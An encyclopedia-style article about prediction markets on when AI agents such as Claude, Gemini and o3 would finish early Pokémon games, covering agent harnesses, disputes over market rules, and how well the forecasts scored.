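# Prediction markets on when AI agents would finish Pokémon games

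## The Pokémon runs and the markets opened on them

From early 2025, forecasters ran small prediction markets on whether and when an AI system would finish one of the first Pokémon video games. A prediction market trades shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so traders can read the price of a share as the probability of the event. The AI systems were large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series. An Anthropic employee and a few independent developers livestreamed the models playing the games. Claude's stream started the trend, but Gemini finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, while Claude did not finish Pokémon Red until May 2026. Most of the betting was in play money on Manifold, a website where any user can open a market.

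### What finishing the game takes

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical role-playing games for Nintendo's Game Boy, a handheld console, and both first came out in Japan in 1996. The player walks a character through towns, roads and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon, and trains them by fighting other trainers' Pokémon. Eight towns have a gym, and the player wins a badge by beating its leader. With all eight badges, the player can enter Victory Road, the last cave, and then face the Elite Four and the Champion in five battles in a row. A player who loses any of these battles must start again from the first. Beating the Champion ends the main story and counts as finishing the game.

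Much of the difficulty comes between the gyms. Mount Moon, near the start, is a maze of ladders and dead ends. Small trees, water and boulders block the way until the player has found the moves Cut, Surf and Strength and taught them to a Pokémon. To get Surf, the player has to cross the Safari Zone, a park that limits the number of steps per visit. Silph Co., an eleven-floor office tower, has doors that open only with a card key found on one of the floors. In Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto floor switches to open barriers. Google's description of these boulder puzzles, reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), compares them to the warehouse game Sokoban.

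An average human gets through all this in about 26 hours. No single obstacle demands much cleverness, but many depend on something done earlier, and a player who forgets where a door or an item was can wander for a long time.

### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it needs software to connect it to the game. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* describes Gemini's setup. An emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy, runs the game and supplies a screenshot along with data from the game's memory, including the character's position, the Pokémon on the team and the layout of the map. Gemini responds with a command, such as "A" or a direction, and the software presses that button. This loop then repeats. Each pass through it is called a step, and a model running in such a loop is called an agent.

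A playthrough can take tens of thousands of steps, far more than fit in a model's context window, so Gemini's software replaced older messages with a summary about every 100 actions. Without something like this, the agent would lose track of what it had already explored.

Developers call the software around the model the harness, or scaffold. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the model's instructions, helper agents for special jobs, reusable routines and a memory. Harnesses vary widely in how much of this they contain. In July 2026 the blogger qingze tested a Claude model with only the current screenshot, the model's own notes and a tool for pressing buttons (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*). Gemini's first harness for Blue provided much more, including a text map of explored ground and separate helpers for finding paths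 and solving boulder puzzles.

The difference affects how to read any finish date. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues organized a competition on a later game, Pokémon Emerald, and found in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2026) that no leading model made more than trivial progress in the game without a sophisticated harness. They also argue that the earlier runs could not be compared because they used different games, harnesses and measures of progress. For example, they ask whether Gemini 3 Pro's completion in 173 hours was a better result than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road.

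The same paper mentions that a reinforcement learning program, which learned by trial and error in the game itself, also completed Red. The LLM runs drew a different sort of interest because Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models that people otherwise use for writing and programming.

### The runs, from February 2025 to September 2026

According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's clients build agents, began the Claude project on the side around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to see how Claude handled very long tasks. The project became public on 24 February 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) charted successive Claude models' progress through Pokémon Red. Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the story begins, while the new Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges.

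That same week Anthropic started a Twitch stream called Claude Plays Pokémon. Hershey told The Information that he suspected 3.7 Sonnet would not finish, and he expected it to have particular trouble with the Safari Zone even if it escaped Mount Moon. The model did not finish, as he suspected, and never got beyond three badges.

On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, started a similar stream with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pokémon Blue. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives the dates. Gemini became Champion on 2 May, after 813 hours. Zhang had kept building and changing the harness during that run, so on 22 May he began a second run with a harness he left unchanged. It took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first, so it would have finished around 8 June if it ran without interruption.

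OpenAI's o3 followed within days, playing Red. The best evidence for the date is a Manifold market, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, where a trader reported o3's victory and the question settled as YES on 12 June 2025. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, took 6,470 steps, or about seven days, compared with 18,184 steps and more than 15 days for o3. Zhang's project moved on to harder games. *Continual Harness* reports that Gemini beat Yellow Legacy, a fan-made variant, on its hard mode in August 2025, and Pokémon Crystal in November.

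Claude's progress was slower. Claude Opus 4 played on the stream from May to August 2025 without finishing, and both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 later reached Victory Road and got stuck there. By then Zhang's project was giving Gemini less and less help. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue with a harness roughly comparable to Claude's. It no longer had the ready-made helpers for pathfinding and boulders, though it could still write its own pathfinding programs.

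Claude Opus 4.7 finally finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that scored its own AI forecasts that August, confirms the month and puts the run at about 112,000 steps over several months. That length appears to be a mix-up, since Opus 4.7's run took about 325 hours, or two weeks of continuous play, and 112,000 is the number of steps Opus 4.5 spent in one building, the Cinnabar Mansion.

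A month later Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Fable 5, had finished Pokémon FireRed using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. FireRed is the 2004 remake of Red, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The run took about 50 hours by Planned Obsolescence's count, while an average human needs about 30.

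The latest finish was by Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of choices. In September 2026, Downing (2026) reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev had completed the game in under a week. Jev would not have counted in a market on LLMs because it isn't one, though an LLM, Claude Opus 5, coached it when it got stuck.

### The markets

Manifold's currency is mana (Ṁ), play money that users cannot cash out. In a yes-or-no market, a YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If a share costs Ṁ0.30, a trader who puts the chance at 45% expects to gain 0.45 − 0.30 = Ṁ0.15 per share, and so has a reason to buy. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the current price serves as the market's estimate of the probability. Manifold also offered cash prizes on selected questions through a second currency, but every question had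 a version in mana.

The person who creates a question on Manifold also writes its rules and normally resolves it as YES, NO or "N/A", which cancels the market and undoes the trades. Creators often clarify their rules in the comments after trading has begun, and Manifold adds AI-written summaries of those clarifications to the question. The creator's judgment therefore matters a lot, especially when a run is unusual. SaviorofPlant, who ran markets on individual Claude runs, warned traders, "I am N/Aing anything that is annoying to resolve."

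Four Manifold users, trading under their own names or pseudonyms, set the main questions there:

- Sketchy, in *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025), asked whether any LLM would win all the badges and beat the Elite Four and the rival in a regular Pokémon game by the end of the year, with only limited outside help.
- Steve Sokolowski, in *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer* (2025), offered a ladder of dates, 20 of them by 19 April, running from 22 April to 15 September 2025, and asked of each whether an AI model would have finished Red or Blue by then.
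- BraydonDymm set up the race that o3 settled, asking whether some other LLM would finish Red before any Claude model did.
- SaviorofPlant, in *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), collected dozens of small events in Claude Opus 4's run, such as whether Claude would obtain a bicycle or enter Rock Tunnel before step 40,000, and any still open when the game was reset became NO.

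Together, the prices in Sokolowski's format give a forecast of when the finish will come, which a single yes-or-no question does not. If a ladder stands at 10% for the end of June and 19% for mid-August, traders see a 9% chance of a finish between those dates.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, estimates the date without any trading. Each forecaster enters a probability distribution, a curve that spreads their confidence over the possible dates. The site combines the curves and displays a median, the date by which the group thinks the game is as likely as not to be finished, with a range around it. Forecasters are rewarded with a score for accuracy. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on 11 March 2025 and covered dates up to the end of that year. Claude had not beaten the Champion by then, but forecasters had a second question, on when Claude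 would beat Pokémon in 2026. Both questions were only about Claude, so the victories of Gemini and o3 could not settle them.

Traders on Polymarket, the best-known of the three sites, bet real money in cryptocurrency. An outside system called UMA, rather than the question's writer, decides the outcome. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, others have a period in which to dispute it, and holders of UMA's token vote if the dispute persists. Polymarket has listed many contracts on AI, including one on the Chatbot Arena ranking of language models that the tracking site Orrery shows was settled through UMA. It also had a contract on the review score of a new Pokémon game. But repeated searches have turned up no Polymarket contract on a language model finishing a Pokémon game, and the documented trading on these runs was on Manifold.

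## How much help from the harness the market rules allowed

Anyone who wrote a market on the Pokémon runs had to decide how much help a winning model could get from its harness. In the spring of 2025, traders debated this by comparing David Hershey's harness for Claude with Joel Zhang's for Gemini. Neither developer had published his full code, so the traders relied on descriptions of the harnesses and on what they could see in the streams.

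### What the two harnesses supplied

The blog post *claude plays pokemon* describes Claude's harness as it was in the first weeks of the stream. Claude had one tool for pressing buttons, one for editing its notes, and one, called the navigator, for walking to a chosen spot. After each move it received a screenshot and data from the game's memory, including its coordinates, badges, items and the health of its Pokémon. An overlay on the screenshot marked passable squares in cyan and impassable ones in red.

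The overlay compensated for Claude's poor reading of the screen. Claude confused ordinary houses with Pokémon Centers, where players heal their team, and sometimes mistook its own character for someone else. The colors helped only partly. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, reports that Gemini and Claude still identified open ground as buildings.

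With the navigator, Claude chose a square, and ordinary software worked out the shortest route there and pressed the buttons. The square had to be on the current screen, so Claude still had to figure out which way a cave's exit was. In the stream's second run, Claude spent 78 hours in the Mount Moon cave.

The notes were Claude's long-term memory, and the software kept them when it replaced the conversation with a summary. Claude wrote them itself, and they contained mistakes. One entry put the character at the entrance of the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City when it was in front of another house. After each summary, a second language model checked the notes for gaps and contradictions.

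Zhang gave Gemini a text map. The software recorded each tile Gemini had seen and read the tile's type, such as water, grass or a tree that Cut can remove, from the game's memory. It marked warps (doors, ladders and other squares that lead to another area) with their destinations, counted Gemini's visits to each tile, and calculated which tiles Gemini could currently reach. Gemini could always see the explored part of the current area on the map, while unexplored ground stayed blank.

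This map gave Gemini much of the information it would otherwise have had to see on the screen or remember. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model struggled to use the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, Gemini played about as well from the text alone.

Gemini could also call on two helpers, each a separate instance of Gemini with its own instructions. One, the pathfinder, planned long routes by simulating a search algorithm in its reasoning, and it found paths of up to 50 moves, or 150 in extreme cases. This made up for Gemini's habit of heading straight for a target that looked close, even when the only way there was a long detour. The Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's underground base, has a maze with such detours, where some floor tiles send the player sliding. The pathfinder could solve it on the first try when given the whole maze at once.

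The boulder strategist did the same job for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Its prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a solution, but the model had to find the sequence of pushes itself. Both helpers depended on the model's own reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, could not find similarly long routes and often failed to find simpler ones.

A third instance, Guidance Gemini, criticized the main model's play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. Zhang intended it to catch false beliefs, but it could also reinforce them. Gemini spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in the later remakes of the game, and Google's report names Guidance Gemini as one source of such fixations. For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game before, which seems to have helped.

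### Sketchy's rules and the boulder strategist

In *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, Sketchy let developers make general improvements during a run, provided the model could then play the whole game without further changes, but barred help aimed at a particular obstacle. Sketchy also wanted ordinary software, or "non-LLM programmatic assistance", kept to a minimum. Sketchy considered Claude's navigator "a little bit cheating" and added, "Something roughly twice as bad would maybe start to not count." The rules allowed knowledge files, custom prompts and unusual ways of presenting the game, but not training a model specifically on Pokémon or other video games.

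The first ruling came on 2 May 2025, the day Gemini finished Blue. Julian Bradshaw, a trader in the market, reported the finish and argued against counting it. He had already compared the two harnesses in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) and concluded that the runs were not comparable. His main example of a disqualifying change was the boulder strategist, which Zhang had added after Gemini had solved two of the four Victory Road puzzles alone and was making slow progress on the rest. Sketchy agreed that the run was "significantly over the boundary of mid-game tweaks." This follows from the rules, because the strategist helped Gemini with a specific obstacle it was facing at the time.

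Zhang began another run on 17 May and restarted it on 22 May so viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude run. This time the strategist was there from the beginning. When a trader called DarklyMade asked whether the run would count, Sketchy said it would, and on 4 June defended that answer in a long exchange with Bradshaw and another trader, jack. Sketchy called the strategist "the worst part to me" but accepted it because the rules had never banned game-specific prompts, "it's still LLMs making the decisions here," and the strategist was "baked in from the start of the run."

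So the same tool counted against a run in May and was acceptable in June. The distinction makes sense because a developer who adds a tool partway through has noticed that the model is stuck, worked out why and supplied a remedy, whereas a model with an unchanged harness has to get itself unstuck. The second run also directly tested Sketchy's condition that the model be able to finish without further changes.

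However, the rule did little to stop developers from using what they had learned in an earlier run. Zhang knew where Gemini had struggled, and the second run started with his fixes in place. Karten and colleagues, including Zhang, later wrote that the Blue harness "relied on hand-authored specialists", naming the pathfinder and the boulder strategist. "Hand-authored" may be a slight overstatement, since Gemini wrote most of the prompts for both, according to Google's report, but Zhang decided that the model needed them.

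The harness did not stay entirely fixed during the second run either. Bradshaw knew of two changes:

- When a planned route ran into a moving character, the software now waited for the character to move instead of bumping into it.
- The software had treated trees that Cut can remove as impassable if Gemini had put the item that teaches Cut into storage. Zhang corrected this.

Zhang regarded the first change as a way to save time and the second as a bug fix. On his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he had promised not to intervene unless Gemini became "hard-stuck due to a system limitation", in which case he would improve the harness and start over. Strictly speaking, both changes broke that promise. They hardly matter for Sketchy's rules, because neither gave Gemini instructions for getting past an obstacle, and the second only removed false information the harness had been giving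 it.

Harness faults of this sort could be serious. In one run Gemini landed on a square of the Cycling Road, a slope that constantly pushes the player south. A human player could have pressed the buttons fast enough to get off the square, but the harness did not allow such fast presses. After four hours Gemini found another way out by using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited.

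### The dispute over the map

The map was the harder case because ordinary software built it, so the second limit applied. At first jack took that limit to cover help of every kind and thought the Gemini harness exceeded it. Bradshaw replied that the boulder strategist was only Gemini with a different prompt. Bradshaw appears to have had a stake in the answer, since a tag on his reply shows he bought Ṁ500 of YES. jack accepted the point and turned to the map, noting that Claude's navigator worked only on the current screen while Gemini's map covered the whole area.

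Bradshaw argued for allowing it because the map filled in only as Gemini explored, which made it "arguably an allowed knowledge file system". He also argued that all the leading runs used harnesses of this general kind. Claude and o3 also received data from the game's memory, and Sketchy had written the market with Claude's harness in mind. Bradshaw quoted a chat in which the operators of the Claude and Gemini streams compared the game quirks each had needed to handle, such as neighboring tiles at different heights that the player cannot walk between. jack answered that Claude's information was simpler and less reliable, because its overlay marked doors and gates as unreachable.

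Sketchy could see both sides but leaned toward thinking the map was less than twice as bad as Claude's navigator. Sketchy then decided to be "definitive" and said the run would count if it finished with the current setup, adding, "But it's on the edge and I will approach any further assistance with skepticism." By 7 June, traders had *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* at 85%.

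When Gemini finished, Bradshaw passed on an objection from Discord that went against his own view. A user called MrCheeze had written that the automatic mapping was "more like 100x as much help as Claude's navigator". MrCheeze pointed to the Safari Zone, where the player pays 500 in game money to enter and may take only 500 steps. Random wandering, which can eventually get a player out of Mount Moon, would use up the visit there. MrCheeze thought that no model at the time could move cleanly enough to get through without a map of where it had been.

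Bradshaw again compared the map to a knowledge file. He added that, as far as he knew, Claude had never reached the Safari Zone, and that it might get through by writing down the paths it had tried. o3 had already got through, but with a similar mapping tool, so its success did not show whether a model could do it without one. Gemini's record did not show this either, since it also had the map, but it does show how hard the Safari Zone is. Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second to get both moves it had come for.

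MrCheeze's reading of the rule seems better. Claude decided what to write in its notes and could get it wrong, as it did with the Pokémon Center. Gemini's software gave much more help than a knowledge file, because it recorded every tile correctly whether or not Gemini understood what it saw, and then calculated which tiles were reachable. But the figure of 100 was a guess and Sketchy's "twice as bad" had no unit, so nobody could show that the map was over the limit. Newer Claude models later reached Victory Road, so they must have got past the Safari Zone, but traders could not know that in June 2025.

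A trader called AhronMaline gave a separate reason to count the run, pointing out that Sketchy had explicitly approved it and that people had bet accordingly. "No room for second thoughts after the fact," AhronMaline wrote. Sketchy replied that the only thing left to verify was that the harness had not changed again, and resolved the market as YES on 10 June. In the closing comment, Sketchy conceded that some people might consider the map too much help, but maintained that "this is a large language model making its own decisions that beat Pokémon."

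### Gemini's first run under three sets of rules

Whether Gemini had "beaten Pokémon" on 2 May depended on which market a trader was in.

| Market | Changes during the run | Other condition that mattered | Gemini's first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchy | General improvements only | Little help from ordinary software | Excluded |
| Sokolowski | Allowed, including new prompts | No human may press a button or tell the model to take a specific action | Disputed |
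| BraydonDymm | No human help after setup | The game must be Pokémon Red | Did not count |

In *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer*, Steve Sokolowski did not mind the changes that disqualified the run in Sketchy's view. A developer could tell the model mid-run to "use 8 memory files instead of 4," for example, and adding a boulder strategist would probably have been fine too. The problem was a hint that Zhang had given Gemini in the Rocket Hideout, where the player needs the Lift Key to reach the gang's leader. One of the gang's members drops the key after losing a battle, but in Red and Blue the player has to talk to him a second time before he does, and Zhang told Gemini this.

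A trader called lemon10 found this on Zhang's Twitch page and asked whether it invalidated the run. Sokolowski called it "a really fine line" and asked what others thought. He argued that the second conversation was necessary only because of a bug, which the game's makers fixed in Pokémon Yellow, and that a human player might also have been stuck forever without being told. His argument is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but the rule made no exception for bugs, and "talk to him again" is a very specific instruction.

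The Lift Key may not have been the only problem. Another trader, JoeandSeth, had heard that Gemini was once given an exact position to walk to, but had low confidence in this. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes a similar case, in which Zhang told Gemini directly to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout and solve the maze there, but Gemini left anyway. The instruction might still have disqualified the run under Sokolowski's wording, which barred giving one like it whether or not the model followed it.

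In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang rejected the charge of cheating. He said that he was still developing the harness during the first run, that he had stepped in to improve Gemini's general reasoning, and that his only specific hint was about the Lift Key. He added that Hershey's project had gone through similar refinements before its stream began. He called the question of the map "subjective" and defended the map by arguing that human players build one in their heads, which language models could not yet do on their own.

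The comparison with Claude is partly fair, since both developers adapted their harnesses to the game and Zhang did so in public. His account of the hints is harder to accept in full, because the instruction to stay on one floor and the helper built for the boulder puzzles were both specific. But Zhang asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark, and he had never agreed to any market's rules.

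For Sokolowski's traders, the dispute affected four or five of the 20 dates. If the first run counted, every date from 8 May onward should have resolved as YES. If only the second counted, the four dates from 8 May to 31 May should have resolved as NO, and the length of the run alone isn't enough to determine the answer for 8 June. In April, Sokolowski had predicted that Zhang would probably run the game again without changes and that this "would delay the resolution date." How he resolved the question is unknown, because searches have found only a saved copy from 19 April 2025, two weeks before Gemini first finished.

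BraydonDymm's rules for *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* clearly excluded both of Gemini's runs because Gemini had played Blue. The first run would have been disqualified anyway because of Zhang's interventions. A trader congratulated Gemini in the comments, but the market stayed open until o3 finished Red in June.

BraydonDymm set no limit on the harness, as long as it was in place before the start. One trader complained that even Claude was getting too much help and that the race could become a contest over who wrote the best scaffolding. Another imagined an extreme case in which a program reads the game's random seed from memory and looks up the matching button-by-button walkthrough in a library of 256. A language model that only called this program would arguably have satisfied the rules.

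## What the prices predicted and what happened

Because of these rules, a low price could mean that traders expected a model to be slow or its run not to count. The only surviving prices come from copies of the market pages saved on a few days. The table compares them with the outcomes and gives each a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

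| Question | Date of price (2025) | Traders | Mana traded | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model finishes Red or Blue by 8 May (Sokolowski) | 19 April | 16 | Ṁ1,704 | 4% | Disputed | 0.92 or 0.0016 |
| The same by 30 June | 19 April | 16 | Ṁ1,704 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The same by 23 August | 19 April | 16 | Ṁ1,704 | 19% | Yes | 0.66 |
| The same by 31 August | 19 April | 16 | Ṁ1,704 | 32% | Yes | 0.46 |
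| The same by 15 September | 19 April | 16 | Ṁ1,704 | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |
| Another LLM finishes Red before Claude (BraydonDymm) | 1 March | 5 | Ṁ135 | 44% | Yes | 0.31 |
| The same | 10 March | 6 | Ṁ285 | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| The same | 16 April | 10 | Ṁ505 | 41% | Yes | 0.35 |
| Any LLM finishes a Pokémon game in 2025 (Sketchy) | 7 June | 84 | Ṁ15,000 | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Claude finishes its first game in 2025 (Metaculus) | 3 July | 5 | None | 95% | No | 0.90 |
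| Claude Opus 4 gets four badges before a reset (SaviorofPlant) | 13 July | 110 | Ṁ84,000 | 73% | No | 0.53 |
| The same | 3 August | 110 | Ṁ86,000 | 37% | No | 0.14 |

Sokolowski's and SaviorofPlant's markets had many answers each, and their trader and mana figures cover all of the answers together.

### Reading the ladder of dates

Subtracting neighboring prices on Sokolowski's ladder gives the chance of a finish in each interval. On 19 April, the prices in *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer* climbed slowly from 1.5% for 22 April to 19% for 23 August, and then jumped:

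| Interval | Calculation | Chance of a finish |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 23 August | 19 − 19 | 0% |
| 23 to 31 August | 32 − 19 | 13% |
| 31 August to 8 September | 34 − 32 | 2% |
| 8 to 15 September | 54 − 34 | 20% |
| Later or never | 100 − 54 | 46% |

Taken literally, the prices implied no chance of a finish in one week of August and a 13% chance in the next eight days. They also implied that a finish was almost twice as likely in the 23 days after 23 August as in the preceding four months. Nobody in the comments gave a reason to expect this.

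Thin trading is a better explanation. The 16 traders had exchanged an average of only Ṁ85 on each date, so a small bet could move a price a long way, and the price would stay there until someone corrected it. Even in Sketchy's busier market, one bet of Ṁ1,000 moved the price from 79% to 85%.

Manifold's *What milestones will the (on-screen) Step Count reach in ClaudePlaysPokemon?* had a similar distortion on 10 April, with seven traders and Ṁ506. The chance of Claude's stream reaching one million steps was 27%, the same as its chance of reaching two million, which implied that a stream that reached the first milestone was certain to reach the second. In early March a trader had counted at least 5,000 steps a day. At 5,000 a day, the second million would take another 200 days, during which Anthropic could have ended the stream or Claude could have finished the game.

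Traders did sometimes check whether prices were consistent with each other. In Manifold's *What will happen during the first run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), one trader pointed out that Claude getting Surf should always have a higher price than Claude catching a legendary Pokémon, because a player needs Surf to reach any of them. But this kind of check catches only contradictions. Sokolowski's prices never fell from one date to a later one, so they were logically possible, though implausible.

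### Whether traders expected slowness or disqualification

Gemini finished Blue on 2 May, six days before a deadline that traders had given a 4% chance of being met. The squared error of that price is (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92 if the run counted, which is close to the worst possible, and (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016 if it did not, which is nearly perfect.

The price combined the chance that Gemini would finish in time with the chance that Sokolowski would accept the run. A trader who expected a disqualification might have put these at 40% and 10%, and one who expected Gemini to be slow might have put them at 5% and 80%, but both would have arrived at 4%. By 19 April, traders already had grounds to expect a disqualification, because the Lift Key hint and the rumored navigation instruction had both come up in their comments.

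The prices for later dates suggest that expected disqualification was only one reason the odds were low. Sokolowski had told traders that Zhang would probably repeat a successful run without changes. The first run took 813 hours, or about 34 days, so a repeat that started right after it and went at the same speed would have ended in early June. A trader who was confident in Gemini and worried only about the rules should have priced a finish by the end of June well above 10%, and one by the end of July well above 18%. Most of the money must have come from people who doubted that any model would finish that soon, or that Zhang would try again so quickly.

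Over all 20 dates, the ladder's average Brier score is 0.64 if the first run counts. If only the second counts, it is between 0.42 and 0.46, depending on whether Gemini finished in time for the 8 June date. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored better in either case. These scores are weaker evidence against the traders than 20 separate bad forecasts would be, because one or two finishes decided every date after April.

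Traders betting on the race between models made a smaller error in the same direction. On 1 March, the price of *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* was 44%. The remaining 56% covered both Claude finishing first and no model finishing Red before the market closed in 2027. Zhang's Gemini stream began on 28 March, but the price rose only from 38% on 10 March to 41% on 16 April. Traders may have doubted Gemini's chances, or noticed that it was playing Blue rather than Red.

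Those three prices are little more than opening guesses, because traders had bet only Ṁ505 by 16 April. The total was about Ṁ12,000 when the market resolved on 12 June, so roughly 96% of the trading came after 16 April. The saved copies don't show how quickly traders reacted to Gemini's finish or to the start of o3's run. Twenty people traded in total. Two of them made most of the profit, Ṁ594 and Ṁ429, and the next most successful made Ṁ35.

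Sketchy's market has the best score in the table, but its question was also the easiest. When *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* stood at 85% on 7 June, Sketchy had already promised to count Gemini's second run. Gemini had more than six months left to finish that run and needed three days at most. A trader who bought at 85% earned Ṁ0.15 per share, mainly for taking the risk that Gemini would get extra help or that Sketchy would reconsider.

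Sketchy also linked to a companion market on Claude. Its price would have made a useful comparison, but searches have found no saved copy.

### Forecasts for Claude

Forecasters on Metaculus made the opposite mistake and expected Claude to finish much too soon. On 3 July 2025, the five forecasters on the question about Claude's first finish had a median prediction of 13 July. They gave a 25% chance of a finish before 12 June, 25% after 4 September, and 4.9% after the end of the year. Claude finished in May 2026, about ten months after the median date.

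This forecast may have been out of date. It still gave a one-in-four chance that Claude had finished by 12 June, three weeks earlier, and a forecaster who was keeping up would have known that it had not. The forecasters may have had little reason to update, because Metaculus's spot scoring uses the forecast standing at one moment, which the page listed as 15 March, four days after the question opened.

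The forecast is still inaccurate after excluding the dates that had already passed. If the probability was spread evenly between 12 June and 13 July, about 42% of the total fell before 3 July. Rescaling the remaining 58% to 100% moves the median to late August and raises the chance of a finish after the end of the year to only 4.9 / 58 = 8%.

The traders following Claude's run on Manifold were less optimistic. On 13 July they gave Claude Opus 4 a 41% chance of obtaining the Lift Key, which comes well before the end of the game. That forecast covered only Opus 4, and a newer Claude model could still have finished by December. But a 95% chance of Claude finishing in 2025 would have required great confidence in a model that had not yet been on the stream.

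By August, Metaculus had eight forecasters and their estimate was later than 31 December 2025, so they had corrected the error months before the year ended. In the comments on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, one participant later recalled regularly posting progress reports and impressions, and thought these had helped make the forecast too early. This is plausible, since the earlier forecast came from only five people. Averaging forecasts helps when people make different mistakes, but these five may all have been relying on one optimistic viewer.

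The same participant thought forecasters were doing "great" on the 2026 question. According to another comment in the thread, since February they had mostly expected a finish in May or June. The finish came in May, so that is impressive, but the question had also become easier. Claude had by then reached Victory Road, so forecasters could concentrate on when a model able to get past that one known obstacle would arrive.

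In 2025, traders had trouble even identifying which part of the game would delay Claude most. SaviorofPlant thought Claude probably couldn't get Surf from the Safari Zone without very specific hints, and another trader called the area "the true AI run killer" because each attempt costs money. Opus 4.5 eventually got through the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps, right after spending more than 50,000 steps in Silph Co.

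Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) includes an individual forecast to compare with the market prices. In mid-January 2026, its author gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's harness gave. People whose views the author respected had thought that set of forecasts somewhat too bullish. In August the author judged that this one had already come true, which gave it a Brier score of 0.04. Claude Fable 5's 50-hour FireRed run is much better evidence for that judgment than Opus 4.7's far longer run.

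### Bets that a reset could settle

Most of the betting on the Pokémon runs was on small events along the way. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of Manifold markets by author, shows 136 traders and 97,000 mana in trading (marked with a dollar sign in the listing) for the market on Claude's second run, more than the three main markets on finishing had together. Later runs drew fewer traders. The fourth-run market had 111, and Accrue lists 91 for Opus 4.5's run, 73 for Opus 4.6's and, as of June 2026, 37 for the run in which Opus 4.7 finished the game.

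The prices in SaviorofPlant's markets reflected both Claude's ability and the timing of resets. A reset resolved every open answer to NO, so a price of 73% for "Claude gets 4 gym badges" was the market's estimate of the chance that Opus 4 would win a fourth badge before the next reset. Resets tended to come with new models. Opus 4.5, for example, lost its place in Victory Road when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

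The expected time until a reset can greatly change the chance that Claude wins a badge first. As a simple model, suppose Claude wins a badge at a constant average rate of *a* per week and resets happen at a constant average rate of *r* per week. The chance that the badge comes first is *a* / (*a* + *r*). If Claude needs ten weeks on average and a reset comes after 20 weeks on average, the chance is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 67%. If traders then learn that a new model is close and expect a reset in five weeks on average, the chance drops to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 33%, although Claude plays as well as before.

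The actual price fell by about as much, from 73% in *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* on 13 July to 37% on 3 August. In the meantime, SaviorofPlant had moved the closing date from 15 August to 15 December, which should have raised the price if anything. Expectations of a reset were probably only part of the cause. Claude had reached Celadon City, where the fourth gym leader, Erika, is, by early June, and the longer it failed to beat her, the less likely a win seemed.

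The other answers do little to separate the two causes. The chance of Claude standing next to a sleeping Snorlax, a Pokémon that blocks the road, fell from 81% to 32%, and the chance of it entering Erika's gym fell from 71% to 24%. If traders had simply come to expect an earlier reset, the remaining answers should have fallen sharply too, but the chance of Claude evolving a Pokémon into Clefable barely moved, from 46% to 44%. Traders exchanged only about Ṁ2,000 in those three weeks, so they had probably updated a few prominent answers and not the others. By 3 August, a fourth badge was priced 13 points higher than entering the gym where Claude would normally win it.

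The reset came on or shortly before 7 August, and a trader told SaviorofPlant in the comments on *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* that "all remaining bets resolve no". The four-badge answer appears to have been one of them, since it was still open on 3 August and is missing from the YES answers on the resolved page. Its NO resolution shows that Opus 4 had not won the badge before the reset, but not whether it would have won it with another month.

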